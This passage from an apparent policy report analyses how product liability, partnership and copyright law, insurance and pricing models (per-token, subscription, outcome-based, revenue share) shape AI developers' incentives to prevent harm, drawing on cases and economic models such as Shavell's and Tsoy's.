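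A manufacturer can't use a contract to escape this liability to the injured person. The maker of a defective component can also be liable for the whole loss, so someone injured by a product built on a model may be able to sue the model's developer directly. The directive applies to commercial products whether or not customers pay for them, so a developer can't avoid it by changing its pricing. However, the developer may be able to recover the damages from its customer through an indemnity like OpenAI's, unless the customer can't pay.

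The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. A stranger who lost $500 because an agent leaked their bank details would have to rely on other law, such as data protection rules.

Bad advice is a harder case, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Developers will probably argue that a chatbot's answer is also just information. An injured user could reply that software that generates dangerous advice is itself defective, as a faulty navigation system would be. No court has ruled on this under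 the new directive yet.

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also let the mother pursue Google as an alleged component supplier. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final judgment on these points.

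Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

### Whether a revenue share makes a developer responsible

A developer that shares in a customer's profits could, in theory, become its legal partner. Under the Revised Uniform Partnership Act, which most American states have adopted in some form, someone who receives a share of a business's profits is presumed to be a partner, and partners are generally liable for all of the partnership's debts. In the earlier screening example, a developer with a 5% share and no liability lost $0.5 million by making a product safer. A partner liable for all the harm would save $20 million in expected damages from the same screening.

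In practice this is unlikely, because the Act makes several exceptions. The presumption doesn't apply to profits received as rent, as interest on a loan or as payment for an independent contractor's services, and a developer that supplies a model could usually argue that it is being paid for services. The presumption also doesn't apply to a share of sales, such as the royalty Friar described. An ordinary shareholder isn't a partner either. The risk is greater if the developer also helps to run the business. Two companies can form a partnership without intending to, so calling the developer a contractor in the agreement may not prevent one.

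How a company earns its money matters more in copyright law. A company can be liable for someone else's infringement if it had the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringing activity. In *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H. L. Green* (1963), a chain of stores let another firm sell records in its stores for 10% or 12% of the sales. Some of the records were bootlegs. A federal appeals court held the chain liable even though it hadn't known about the bootlegs. The court contrasted the chain with a landlord who collects a fixed rent and has no control over the tenant.

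A more recent case shows how a flat fee can protect a seller. Music companies won a $1 billion verdict against the internet provider Cox because its subscribers had shared pirated songs. In 2024 an appeals court overturned the finding of vicarious liability, because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the ruling. In March 2026 it also rejected the remaining claim of contributory infringement, which depends on a company's intent rather than its profits.

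By this reasoning, an AI developer that takes 5% of the sales of an infringing video game has a more direct financial interest than one that charges a monthly fee. Per-token pricing falls in between, because the developer earns a little from each infringing request but nothing from the game's success. The other half of the test could discourage monitoring, because the more closely a developer supervises what its customers make, the easier it is to argue that it could have stopped them. No appeals court appears to have distinguished between AI pricing models in this way. The test also covers only copyright, so it wouldn't help someone injured by the game's software.

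### When the responsible company can't pay

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses companies that can cause more harm than they can pay for, like the customer firm with $500 million in the screening example. Suppose a startup with $60 million has a 2% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident, and a safeguard costing $1 million a year would lower the chance to 0.5%. The safeguard would prevent $1.5 million of expected harm a year, but because the startup can lose at most $60 million, it would save only $0.9 million, less than the safeguard costs.

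The startup might buy the safeguard under a negligence rule, which makes it pay only if it was careless. If a court would consider the safeguard reasonable care, buying it would remove the startup's liability, saving it 2% of $60 million, or $1.2 million. The EU's strict rule could therefore give a poorly funded company less reason to be careful than a negligence rule would. But a negligence rule leaves victims uncompensated when the company was careful, and it works well only if the court can tell which safeguards were reasonable.

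A contractual cap on liability affects even the richest developer's incentives much as having few assets would. If the cap is $7,200, the developer has about as much reason to protect that customer as it would if it owned only $7,200.

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2021) examines whether a platform should pay for harm done by firms that use it. If those firms can pay for all the harm they cause, the platform doesn't need to be liable. If they can't, liability gives the platform a reason to find and remove harmful firms, and to charge prices that keep them away. The fake online shop from the section on monitoring fits the second case, since its owners would probably disappear before anyone could sue them.

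Hua and Spier find that the best level of platform liability may be partial. A developer that had to cover every loss might turn away honest small shops because it couldn't check them cheaply. The best level also depends on who gets hurt. A platform's own users will pay less if they expect harm, which gives the platform some reason to protect them even without liability. Bystanders have no such influence.

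In Tsoy's main model, only the customer firms pay for accidents. Tsoy also finds that if the law moves part of that cost to the developer without changing the total liability, nobody's safety investment or profit changes. For example, if AI mistakes cost a travel agency an average of 2 cents per booking and the law makes the developer pay half, the developer raises its fee by 1 cent per booking, and neither company's profit changes.

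Tsoy derives this result only for token fees. It assumes that the developer and each agency negotiate the agency's safety work together with the fee, and that the agencies were paying the full amount before the change. If an agency would have gone bankrupt instead of paying, making the developer liable increases the total that the industry pays. Tsoy's result is therefore compatible with Hua and Spier's, whose case for platform liability is strongest when firms can't pay.

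Entirely new liability can raise or lower safety in Tsoy's model. It makes accidents more expensive, which encourages investment, but it also makes the business less profitable, which shrinks sales and so the benefit of preventing accidents. The incentive to invest is proportional to

(1 − a − w − aₚ)(b + bₚ)

Here 1 is the highest price any buyer would pay for a booking, a is the agency's cost per booking with a perfectly trained model, and w is the cost of running the model. b is the agencies' cost from accidents that more safety data could prevent, and bₚ is the developer's cost from those accidents. aₚ is the part of the developer's new liability that no amount of data would remove.

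Suppose 1 − a − w is 0.5, b is 0.01, the new law sets bₚ at 0.005, and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. If aₚ is 0.05, the incentive rises by 35% and the agencies' total safety level rises by about 16%. If aₚ is 0.2, the incentive falls by 10% and safety falls by about 5%. Making developers pay for accidents they can't prevent could therefore make AI slightly less safe. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so this is not an argument against making developers liable for disasters.

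### Insurance

Insurance can help when a company couldn't otherwise pay, but many insurers are wary of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion, for almost any use of AI, to add to policies that protect directors and professionals. If such exclusions spread, more small firms that buy AI will be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and victims will have more reason to pursue the developer.

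Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the startup Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses that occur when an AI performs worse than expected. A single wrong answer like the one Air Canada's chatbot gave might not qualify, unless the chatbot had been making more mistakes than usual. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with audits against its own safety standard.

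Audits matter because insurance can create moral hazard. If the shop insured against the $60,000 of yearly mistakes and the insurer couldn't see how the shop used the agent, the shop would have little reason to check orders. An insurer that could verify that the shop used a checkpoint might lower the premium by up to $60,000. A reduction that large would more than cover the $36,000 a year that the checkpoint costs the shop in time and lost orders.

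The largest developers' insurance looks small compared with the harm they might cause. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for less than a sixth of the $2 billion disaster in the screening example. OpenAI could pay more from its own funds, but an insurer would have little reason to monitor the risk of losses above the policy limit.

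### Which combinations work

As the screening example showed, bearing part of the harm is enough to give a developer a financial reason to prevent it, provided that part outweighs the income the developer gives up. The table shows the smallest share that would be enough in three other examples from earlier: a checkpoint that stops an agent leaking a stranger's bank details, a stricter filter that also blocks many harmless requests, and closing the fake shop's account.

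| Payment form | Checkpoint | Stricter filter | Closing the fake shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token pricing, free refusals | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Subscription | None | None | None |
| Outcome-based pricing | 0.8% | 44% | 5.4% |
| Revenue share, 5% of sales | 0.9% | 44% | 4.5% |

As long as few subscribers cancel, a subscription seller in these examples would take each precaution even without liability for harm, because doing so saves it computing costs. But it would need some liability before it paid for extra safety checks. A seller that charges per token would take the precautions in all three cases if it were liable for a small share of the harm.

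Sellers paid by outcome or by a share of sales need to bear much more liability, especially when caution means turning away harmless work. An outcome contract would work better if the seller had to pay for harm as well as waive the fee. The cap on that payment should be a fixed sum based on the possible damage rather than the past year's bill. A royalty contract could make the developer pay a percentage of any damages, starting when people first use the product rather than when sales begin.

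Making the developer bear part of the losses isn't enough if the customer controls the precaution. The checkpoint costs the shop $3 per order and prevents an average of $5 in losses to strangers, so the shop will keep it only if it bears at least 60% of those losses. The best arrangement there would leave most of the liability with the shop and a small part with the developer, because the developer chooses the default setting. If the shop couldn't pay its part, the developer or an insurer would have to cover the rest.

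None of these combinations works for a disaster that would bankrupt both companies. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that inability to pay is one of the main reasons to require safeguards by law before harm occurs. A regulator would then have to know which safeguards to require, and the developer usually knows more about that.
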